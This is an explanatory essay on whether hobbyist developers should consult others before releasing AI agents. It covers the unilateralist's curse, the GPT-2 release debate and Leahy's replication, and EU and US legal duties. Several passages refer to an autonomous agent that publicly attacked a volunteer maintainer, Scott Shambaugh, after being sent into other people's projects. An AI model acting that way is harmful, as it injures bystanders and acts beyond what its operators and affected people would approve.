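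A developer who can't talk to anyone can still set a stricter standard, much as sensible bidders offer less than they think a thing is worth. The developer imagines that their own estimate is the highest and asks what the agent would probably be worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how strict to be if the true values of different projects vary around zero as widely as the errors in developers' estimates do. A lone developer should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two developers should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. With four developers, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that any of them releases an agent with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%. It also reduces the chance that an agent worth +1 is released, from almost 100% to 94%.

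Few people know how many rivals they have or how large their errors are, so nobody can use these numbers as they stand. Reasoning alone also has limits. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, considers a group of researchers who each have a private impression of whether publishing a paper would be good. Suppose there are fifteen researchers, each impression is right 75% of the time, and the paper is as likely to be good as bad. If everyone follows their own impression, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time.

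A perfectly rational researcher would see that their choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and would take that silence as a sign that the paper is bad. But the other fourteen would reason the same way and keep quiet whatever they thought, so their silence would prove nothing. In the stable solution, each researcher with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then still comes out 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. Even ideal reasoners would do far better by asking one another, since a majority vote would be wrong only 2% of the time.

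People can also keep their own opinions but let a procedure decide. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They prefer following existing laws and customs where these work, and otherwise voting, but almost any procedure helps, even leaving the decision to the tallest person in the group. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

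If the five developers have the same errors as before, the various procedures give the following results.

| Procedure | Harmful agent (−1) comes out | Good agent (+1) comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release it | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone can veto it | Under 0.1% | 42% |

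A hobbyist can imagine a vote among everyone capable of releasing the agent, and release it only if they think most would be in favour. This takes little effort and works fairly well for people who know that they are unusually optimistic, but it does little for those who assume that everyone agrees with them.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. Some people can't build the agent because they thought it was a bad idea and never learned how, so a vote among those who can is biased towards release. The people the agent would affect may have the strongest claim to a say. Five programmers who like autonomous coding agents might vote to release one that most volunteer maintainers would reject. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without resolving them.

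### Shared errors, lone dissenters and vetoes

These figures assume that the developers make independent errors. People who read the same forums, run the same benchmarks and ask the same chatbot about the risks will tend to make the same errors. If all five developers made identical errors, the harmful agent would be released 16% of the time, and a vote would not change that because they would all agree. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the harmful agent is released about 41% of the time when anyone can release it and about 11% of the time under a majority vote. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful. Five friends from one chat group may be little more informative than one, and a developer will usually learn more from somebody with different training and sources.

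A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, makes a similar point. If most people take their opinions from one guru, the guru's view looks like a consensus even though only one person has thought about it. The commenter recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and worries that pressure to conform would destroy the independent opinions that make a group's judgement worth having.

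The essay defends people who acted alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who tried to make his colleagues wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Societies already discourage dissent in many ways, from withholding promotion to execution, and the essay objects to adding another. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Their hard case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought that leaking it would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

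"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives two replies to the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers while his colleagues kept quiet. People may remember the lone actors who were right and forget the others, and the imagined vote on leaking could include outsiders, who might have wanted to know. The first reply is reasonable, but the second could justify almost any decision, because the voters are chosen afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues more convincingly that many of those who kept quiet were involved in what the papers revealed. The curse concerns people who all want the common good but disagree about how to serve it, and Ellsberg's colleagues had other reasons to keep quiet. A hobbyist with a new agent is rarely in Ellsberg's position, because they can ask people who have nothing to hide and usually lose little by waiting a few weeks for an answer.

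Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, he thinks a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because years of trials will test whether the researcher was too optimistic. In his view, the curse matters most where no such check exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

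Armstrong also thought that small companies had less to worry about than Google or Apple, because regulators could still remove a small company's product after something went wrong. That reassurance applies to an app that runs on its maker's servers, but not to code that anyone can copy, even if a small developer wrote it.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. In the last row of the table, the harmful agent is almost never released, but when five people can each block a good one, at least one of them does so 58% of the time. With ten people, the figure is 82%. The Paris physicists had this kind of power in 1939, when their refusal alone was enough to end the agreement on secrecy. A developer who consults ten people and gives up at the first objection, without weighing the reason behind it, lets the most pessimistic of them decide, which is no wiser than letting the most optimistic decide.

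### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In 2019, a student deciding whether to release an AI model asked the public for help. In February of that year, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published a version with 117 million weights, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

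OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would, and that the field would use the time to discuss what researchers should publish. OpenAI went on to release the model in stages, publishing versions with 345 million and 774 million weights over the next six months.

The decision was very unpopular. Clark says people saw it as odd marketing, as a betrayal of the "open" in OpenAI's name, or as the work of young people who didn't understand the world. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching group fast.ai published the day after the announcement, estimated that anyone could train such a model by renting 80 GPUs for a month, for around $50,000. A company or government could easily afford that, but most students could not.

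### Connor Leahy asks to be proved wrong

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy (2019), then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, describes how he tried to reproduce the largest GPT-2 model. The project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and he spent €600–800 of his own money on preparing the data and testing the code. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends computing power to researchers, donated the rest of the computing power he needed. Whenever he ran short, he mentioned it to the staff, and they usually gave him more without requiring formal qualifications or applications. He trained the model for about a week on hardware that he thought was more powerful than OpenAI's.

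On 6 June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already released his code, instructions for collecting the training data, and a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than any version OpenAI had published by then, so only the release of the full model was open for discussion. In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, he argued that releasing the model might make people better at dealing with false information online. He asked anyone who disagreed to contact him, and later said that he had read every comment, email and message.

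OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and he spoke for about an hour with Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. By his account, they didn't accuse him of anything. They explained that OpenAI had debated the decision at greater length than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful and had a lot to think about, but he still wasn't convinced he should hold the model back.

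Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from advanced AI. The argument that persuaded him was more about future systems than GPT-2. Somebody would eventually build a dangerous system, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of taking each other's safety concerns seriously. If people who delayed a release lost credit or faced ridicule, everyone would rush and take less care. Leahy concluded that the community should respect a colleague's concerns even when they turn out to be mistaken, and that he should start by respecting OpenAI's.

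Leahy announced this on 13 June, a week after his first posts, in an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself, and many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps a majority, had supported the release. He had accepted a general reason for deferring to a decision he still thought was probably unnecessary, rather than simply following the loudest or most common opinion. Deferring for this kind of reason is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

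### The model was much weaker than he thought

Leahy had also misjudged his model. With OpenAI's help, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard collections of text and published the results in his *Addendum*. The scores measure how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

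Leahy's model was much weaker than he had first believed. He doubted that it was even as dangerous at generating text as the version with 117 million weights, which anyone had been able to download since February. He had let his training and test data mix, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and taken his published samples from a half-trained version. Mostly he had assumed that similar code on similar hardware would produce a similar model. He wrote that he "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have, and acted rashly.

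The clearest benefit of Leahy's consultation was that it corrected a factual mistake about his model, which had nothing to do with ethics. He had written at length about whether the world was ready for the model, but it was less capable than he believed. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 and some experience could have told him so, and people with that experience did once he asked. A hobbyist can as easily make the opposite mistake and miss an ability that a specialist would find.

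He kept the model private anyway. He thought he knew how to fix it, and that somebody else could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. Publishing it would also have undermined what he had just written.

Some readers pointed out that this made the decision purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed in a comment that it largely was. A symbolic decision can still help establish a habit, but he gave up very little, so his choice is weak evidence of how people behave when they hold something valuable.

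Others suspected that he cared about status. He was an unknown student whom important people had treated with respect, and his model had turned out to be an embarrassment, so an essay about responsible restraint was the most flattering way out. Status may have been part of his motive, but it doesn't explain why an hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious group he spoke to, failed to change his mind, or why he answered plenty of critics who had only sneered at him. The respect probably made him more willing to listen, which is useful for anyone who wants developers to ask for advice.

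A third complaint was that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately, waited a few days, and gone public only if nobody answered, instead of beginning with a deadline. That would have been more considerate, and much safer if the model had been as powerful as he believed, since thieves and rivals can learn from an announcement where to look. But Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy had the plan been private, so a private email might have reached only the people who failed to persuade him.

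### Two students who went ahead

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the withheld model. They too had no experience with language models and used computing power donated by Google's programme. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. *OpenGPT-2* reports scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests, so theirs was by far the stronger replication.

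Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for the release. First, they argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that if two students could reproduce it with about $50,000 of computing, a great many others could too. Second, they said that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text that such models had written, so publishing one would help people defend themselves. The first reason is the replacement argument, supported here by unusually good evidence. The second is a benefit of release, but defenders could already use Grover, as Gokaslan and colleagues did.

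They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators and got no reply, but they were asking about technical details and how to evaluate the model. Their post doesn't mention asking anyone outside the project whether they should publish. They were less alone than Leahy, since two of their co-authors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were senior researchers at Brown, and the project may have had more internal debate than the post records.

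Leahy and the Brown students could each have released something like GPT-2. Leahy held back after consulting other people, but the students went ahead ten weeks later, so the model came out, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The students were probably right to be optimistic about the risks of this particular model. Clark says all the misuses OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems that came much later.

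The comparison shows that consulting experts can correct a basic error of fact and can be quick, since Leahy got answers within a week. But he asked about the most talked-about model of the year, and OpenAI had good reason to answer. A year later, MrLight wrote to governments and businesses about an obscure project and got no reply. The comparison also can't show that consultation prevents harm, because Leahy's model was too weak to do much damage and nobody knows what the Brown students would have decided if they had talked to Shlegeris.

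### After the releases

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Opinions differed on whether the delay had achieved anything. MIT Technology Review quoted Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the delay hadn't been particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute, which had also released Grover in stages, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned the fanfare.

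Clark now suspects that the delay backfired. He thinks people built their own versions partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an ordinary open release would have led to fewer of them. He was well placed to judge, but he calls it a suspicion, and some of those groups would surely have built large models anyway. His other regret, which is easier to support, is that OpenAI foresaw the right kinds of misuse but not their timing or severity, and ran too few experiments to back up its warnings. He blames this partly on a bubble in which everyone imagined what a well-equipped laboratory like their own could do. In the model's terms, OpenAI's staff shared their errors, so a long internal debate could not remove them.

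Holding back GPT-2 could only have delayed others' access to a model like it. Clark roughly calculated that training it in 2024 cost about $250, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost at around $20.

Leahy was soon publishing models himself. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, initially to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that it had begun half as a joke among friends (*Transcript of Currents 033*). This time the group planned an open release from the start.

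EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends the plan by arguing that safety researchers without rich employers need large models to study. It adds that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published its GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. This looks like a reversal of what Leahy wrote in June 2019, though he had never accepted that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish. EleutherAI says it discussed the risks extensively before deciding, but the people in those discussions had joined in order to build the model, so they were a poor source of independent opinions.

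EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a model might be able to do. The group's largest model, published in 2022, had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Leahy later moved to the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, and now warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

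## Does the law require an individual to notify or consult anyone?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires a private person to notify or consult an authority before releasing an AI system. No law required Connor Leahy to ask anyone before publishing his copy of GPT-2, and most hobbyists are in the same position. The exceptions depend on how much computing went into the model, what the system is for, whether it is part of a business and whose personal data it handles. Rules on compensation for harm after release apply to many more people than these exceptions do.

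### Private persons under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most of its duties on providers, and a provider can be one person working unpaid. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

Lawyers can argue about whether a hobbyist puts anything on the market, because the Act counts only supply in the course of a commercial activity and doesn't define that term. Someone who posts code with no business behind it has a good case for being outside the Act, but the case is weaker if the code advertises the author's paid consulting. The Act also covers putting a system into service, which has no commercial condition, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

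Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts people who use an AI system in a purely personal, non-professional activity, but not those who develop one. Running an agent to sort one's own email qualifies. The experiment that ended in the attack on Scott Shambaugh is harder to classify, since the operator was apparently unpaid but sent the agent into other people's projects. In 2003, the EU's highest court read a similar exemption in privacy law narrowly, holding that it did not cover a church volunteer's website because anyone could visit the site.

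Article 2(12) helps authors more, because it exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. This exemption has three limits. Practices that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation, stay banned. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, remain subject to rules that the EU is still phasing in. Under Article 50, the provider of a system that deals directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A free scaffold whose agent emails strangers could fall under Article 50, so its author may be legally required to make the agent identify itself as an AI.

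Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) also lists Article 25(4), under which a company that builds a hobbyist's open-source tool into a high-risk product can't demand a written agreement from the hobbyist about supplying technical information. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that people can develop and use most AI systems without any additional legal obligations.

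### Computing thresholds

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. When one party makes the model and another builds the system, each has the duties for its own part, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A hobbyist who writes a scaffold around a rented model therefore has no duties for the model itself.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video (*Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The American state laws start at 10²⁶ operations. The table converts these thresholds to costs, assuming a high-end GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

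| Threshold | Operations | Time on one GPU | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifying a model of unknown size | 3.3 × 10²² | 2.6 years | $46,000 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 8 years | $140,000 |
| EU, model presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 790 years | $14 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years | $140 million |

A wealthy individual or a volunteer group with donated computing, like the one Leahy founded, could reach the EU's general-purpose threshold. Even a fairly small model can reach it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* mentions the Commission's examples of models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, which took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. Training Karpathy's nanochat for two hours on eight such GPUs takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold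 is several thousand times higher.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source licence removes the first two duties, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The French consultancy inno3 calls the exemption for open AI largely formal because the copyright policy and the data summary are still required. That complaint is fair for people who train models, but these duties don't apply to someone who publishes only a scaffold.

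BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption. A hobbyist who adds such a clause out of caution would therefore have more paperwork than one who allows any use.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The open-source exemption doesn't cover such a model, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. This is the Act's clearest duty to notify anyone about a model, but a hobbyist is unlikely to trigger it by training one from scratch.

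### Modifying somebody else's model

Hobbyists are far more likely to retrain a published model than to train one from scratch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if they don't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In a collaboration, the provider is usually whoever coordinates it, so an informal group should know which member that is.

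Someone who modifies a model enough to count as its provider has to document only the modification. But if it is a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Lawyers disagree about how firm the one-third threshold is. The Commission's FAQ presents it as a clear test, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls it only an "indicative criterion". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which the Commission will assess case by case.

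The difference could matter to a hobbyist who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model but may greatly change the risk. Under the FAQ's reading, the hobbyist is not a provider, but a regulator who considered the change in risk could decide otherwise. The FAQ is probably the safer guide for ordinary fine-tuning, since the Commission set the threshold high to spare such projects.

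### The American thresholds

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the models that took the most computing to train. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

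| Law | Report a critical safety incident to | Deadline | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws require frontier developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and from 2028 Illinois requires them to hire an independent auditor every year.

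None of these laws excludes individuals. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), counts an individual as a "person", and any person who trains a large enough model is a frontier developer. A billionaire with $140 million to spend on computing could qualify. A billionaire who had no company with large revenues would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but would not face the main fines in California and New York, which apply only to large frontier developers. Individuals whose models fall below the computing threshold do not have these duties.

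The natural reading of SB 53 is that fine-tuning an open model that somebody else trained with 10²⁶ operations does not make someone a frontier developer. The law counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward a frontier model's computing, but the full text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing. The RAISE Act has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves the phrase out, which gives a lawyer slightly more room to argue that fine-tuners are covered, though the natural reading is the same.

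California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their models below the threshold. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states.

Federal law adds no general duty to notify or consult anyone. Keith reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The proposed FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

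The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not legally bind anyone, including the six companies whose executives signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board, which a hobbyist doesn't have. The accord could still affect hobbyists indirectly, because the companies also promised to stop their models from breaking into computer systems, and keeping that promise may lead them to block more of what a hobbyist's agent tries to do. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line from the accord about possibly turning these steps into law later.

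### Liability after harm

Someone harmed by an agent may be able to sue its developer even if the developer broke none of these rules. The RAISE Act expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. In American and English law, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused a foreseeable harm. Negligence law has no minimum amount of computing and no exception for hobbyists.

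In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Someone is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If 20,000 people run an agent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing files worth $5,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The developer might need a weekend to make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, so leaving that step out looks careless. Judges rarely have such exact numbers, but they also weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the effort of preventing it.

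Courts have not settled how far negligence law applies to developers of free software. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a developer can argue that the real cause was misuse by the person running the system. That defence is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable. A licence that disclaims liability may defeat a user's claim, but it is less likely to defeat a claim by a bystander, who never agreed to it.

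The replacement argument, that someone else would have built a similar agent anyway, doesn't help much in court. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally hold each person who carelessly started one liable. By the same reasoning, neither of Parfit's two killers could use the other as an excuse. A developer has an even weaker excuse if someone else might have written a similar agent but didn't.

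The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Hobbyists would get no such protection and would still face ordinary negligence claims.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such code into its own product, the company, rather than the volunteer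 who wrote the code, is liable for the defect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover reputational damage, so Shambaugh could not have used it merely because an agent insulted him in public. He would have needed a defamation claim, and at first he had nobody to sue because the operator was anonymous.

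The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products sold in the EU, also exempts non-commercial open-source software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties start in December 2027. Accepting donations doesn't make a project commercial if the author isn't trying to make a profit, but donations above the project's costs may make it commercial. Lawyers can disagree about whether a popular project is commercial when its sponsors pay its author something close to a salary.

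### One hobbyist, three releases

Suppose a hobbyist in Dublin has written a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. People in Europe and America want to use it.

In the first version, she publishes the scaffold for free under an ordinary open-source licence, and users connect it to a model of their choice. She hasn't trained a model, so the rules for models don't apply. The AI Act exempts the scaffold unless one of the exceptions applies. If the agent posts comments on strangers' projects, she should assume Article 50 applies and make the agent identify itself as an AI by its first contact with a person. The Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act don't cover her, but somebody could still sue her for negligence. She doesn't have to file anything with anyone before or after release.

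In the second version, she runs the same agent on her own server and charges €10 a month. She is clearly a provider, and her customers don't receive the system under an open-source licence. The company that rents her the model remains responsible for the duties that apply to the model. She must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and she is liable for defects under the new directive. If she designs the service to screen job applicants, then once the high-risk rules apply she will also have to assess it and register it in an EU database before offering it.

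Her most important duties come from privacy law, because customers will give the agent access to emails and files. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she must write an impact assessment before processing this data if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. If she can't reduce that risk, she must also consult Ireland's Data Protection Commission before she starts, and it normally has eight weeks to reply. This duty to consult doesn't depend on how powerful the model is.

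For an ordinary coding service, she files nothing with an AI regulator before launch. If she loses personal data, she must notify the Data Protection Commission within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to harm anyone. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't cover a service that people use only through a browser. If she also sells a desktop app, she must notify the national computer-security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency of any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

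In the third version, she retrains an open model with 27 billion weights on 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, and publishes the new weights for free. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about eleven hours on one GPU, or about 1/2,000 of the EU's lowest threshold for modifying a model, so under the Commission's test she isn't the provider of a new model. If she exceeded the threshold, she would have to publish a summary of her additional training data and have a copyright policy by the time of release. She would have to notify the Commission only if the model posed systemic risk.

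An older California law, summarised in the introduction to SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites before they make a system or a substantial modification available to Californians. It has no computing threshold, so it can apply to her even if the frontier laws don't. It also covers free releases and counts fine-tuning as a modification. She should therefore post the description before she publishes the weights, though a lawyer might argue that weights alone aren't yet a "system". She doesn't have to send the description to any authority. If her training examples contain other people's personal data, the GDPR's rules on assessment and consultation apply again.

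### A missing legal duty is not a permission

The three releases create quite different risks, and the legal duties don't closely match them. The free scaffold requires the fewest filings, even though she can't withdraw it or see who uses it. The hosted service carries the most legal duties, although she can switch it off as soon as it causes harm. Lawmakers had sensible reasons for this, but none of them makes the open release safer for bystanders. They wanted to avoid burdening volunteers, and it is easier to regulate someone who has customers and revenue.

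California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The legislature chose to regulate other developers before hobbyists who are below the law's threshold, and no state official has reviewed those hobbyists' agents.

A legal duty can also be morally minor. A developer who forgets to post a description of harmless training data breaks the California law but probably hurts no one. Publishing a scaffold that lets agents post publicly without approval may be legal, even when its author knows what happened to Shambaugh. The author still owes reasonable care to the next volunteer who closes an agent's pull request, but no regulator will check before release whether the author has taken that care.

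## Which outside bodies could a developer consult?

Independent developers who want a second opinion before a release can write to many organisations, but most of these mainly serve other groups. University boards review their own researchers' work, and government institutes test large companies' models.

| Who to ask | Open to an individual? | Binding? | Confidential? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
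| University ethics board | Rarely, except for staff and students | Yes, within the university | Usually | Weeks |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Mostly for Stanford grant applicants | It can hold up a grant | Largely | Part of a grant cycle |
| ACM's ethics committee | Probably, for questions about its Code | Only for members | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Partnership on AI | Anyone can use its online guide | No | Yes, as nobody has to describe the system | Minutes |
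| UK and US safety institutes | Uncertain | No | By agreement | Uncertain |
| EU AI Office | For questions about the AI Act | It can enforce the Act | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| METR and Apollo Research | Uncertain | No | By agreement | Probably weeks for a full test |
| Computer emergency response teams | Yes, for security flaws | No | Until publication | Often about 45 days |
| Hosting platforms | Yes | On their own sites | Often not | Days, usually after release |
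| Independent researchers | Yes | No | Only if they agree | Hours, weeks or never |

### University ethics boards

Universities in the United States have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve research on people before it starts. A hobbyist usually can't submit a project to one, because it oversees only its own university's researchers, but commercial boards review outsiders' studies for a fee. Both kinds know a lot about consent and protecting study participants.

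Institutional review boards know less about harm to people outside a study than about harm to its participants, and they mostly don't consider it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Many boards decline to review research about algorithms at all. A board would probably treat a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold as software research, however many strangers might later run it.

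The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called the project a social experiment, which sounds closer to what a research ethics board usually reviews. But a board might still not have objected. In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately faulty code changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, and the university's board decided that this was not research on human subjects.

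### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover the harms that IRBs leave out. Researchers applying for funding from the university's AI institute must submit a statement with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. In the second part, they say what anyone in their field should do about those risks and how their own design does it.

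At least two academics read each proposal, one from a relevant field and one from another field, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and can ask the researchers to respond or revise. The institute releases the money only once this process is over. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, though the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for further work, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

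These results are encouraging, but they rely on the researchers' own accounts. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of how much the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and a few of the researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. "Influenced" can also mean a modest change. One team, which wanted to measure stress at work, said it would take privacy seriously. The panel asked what the team would build to protect privacy. The team explained how it would protect the data and, after more discussion, promised to describe the system's privacy features in all its papers.

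Another team was building models to interpret remote-sensing data, and acknowledged that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance. It argued that such states could already collect enough data to train their own models, which is close to the replacement argument. The panel pointed out that this assumed those states would find other datasets more attractive, and suggested finding out how people in each area were already being surveilled. Somebody working alone might never have noticed the assumption, but the panel passed the project without asking the team to test it or reply.

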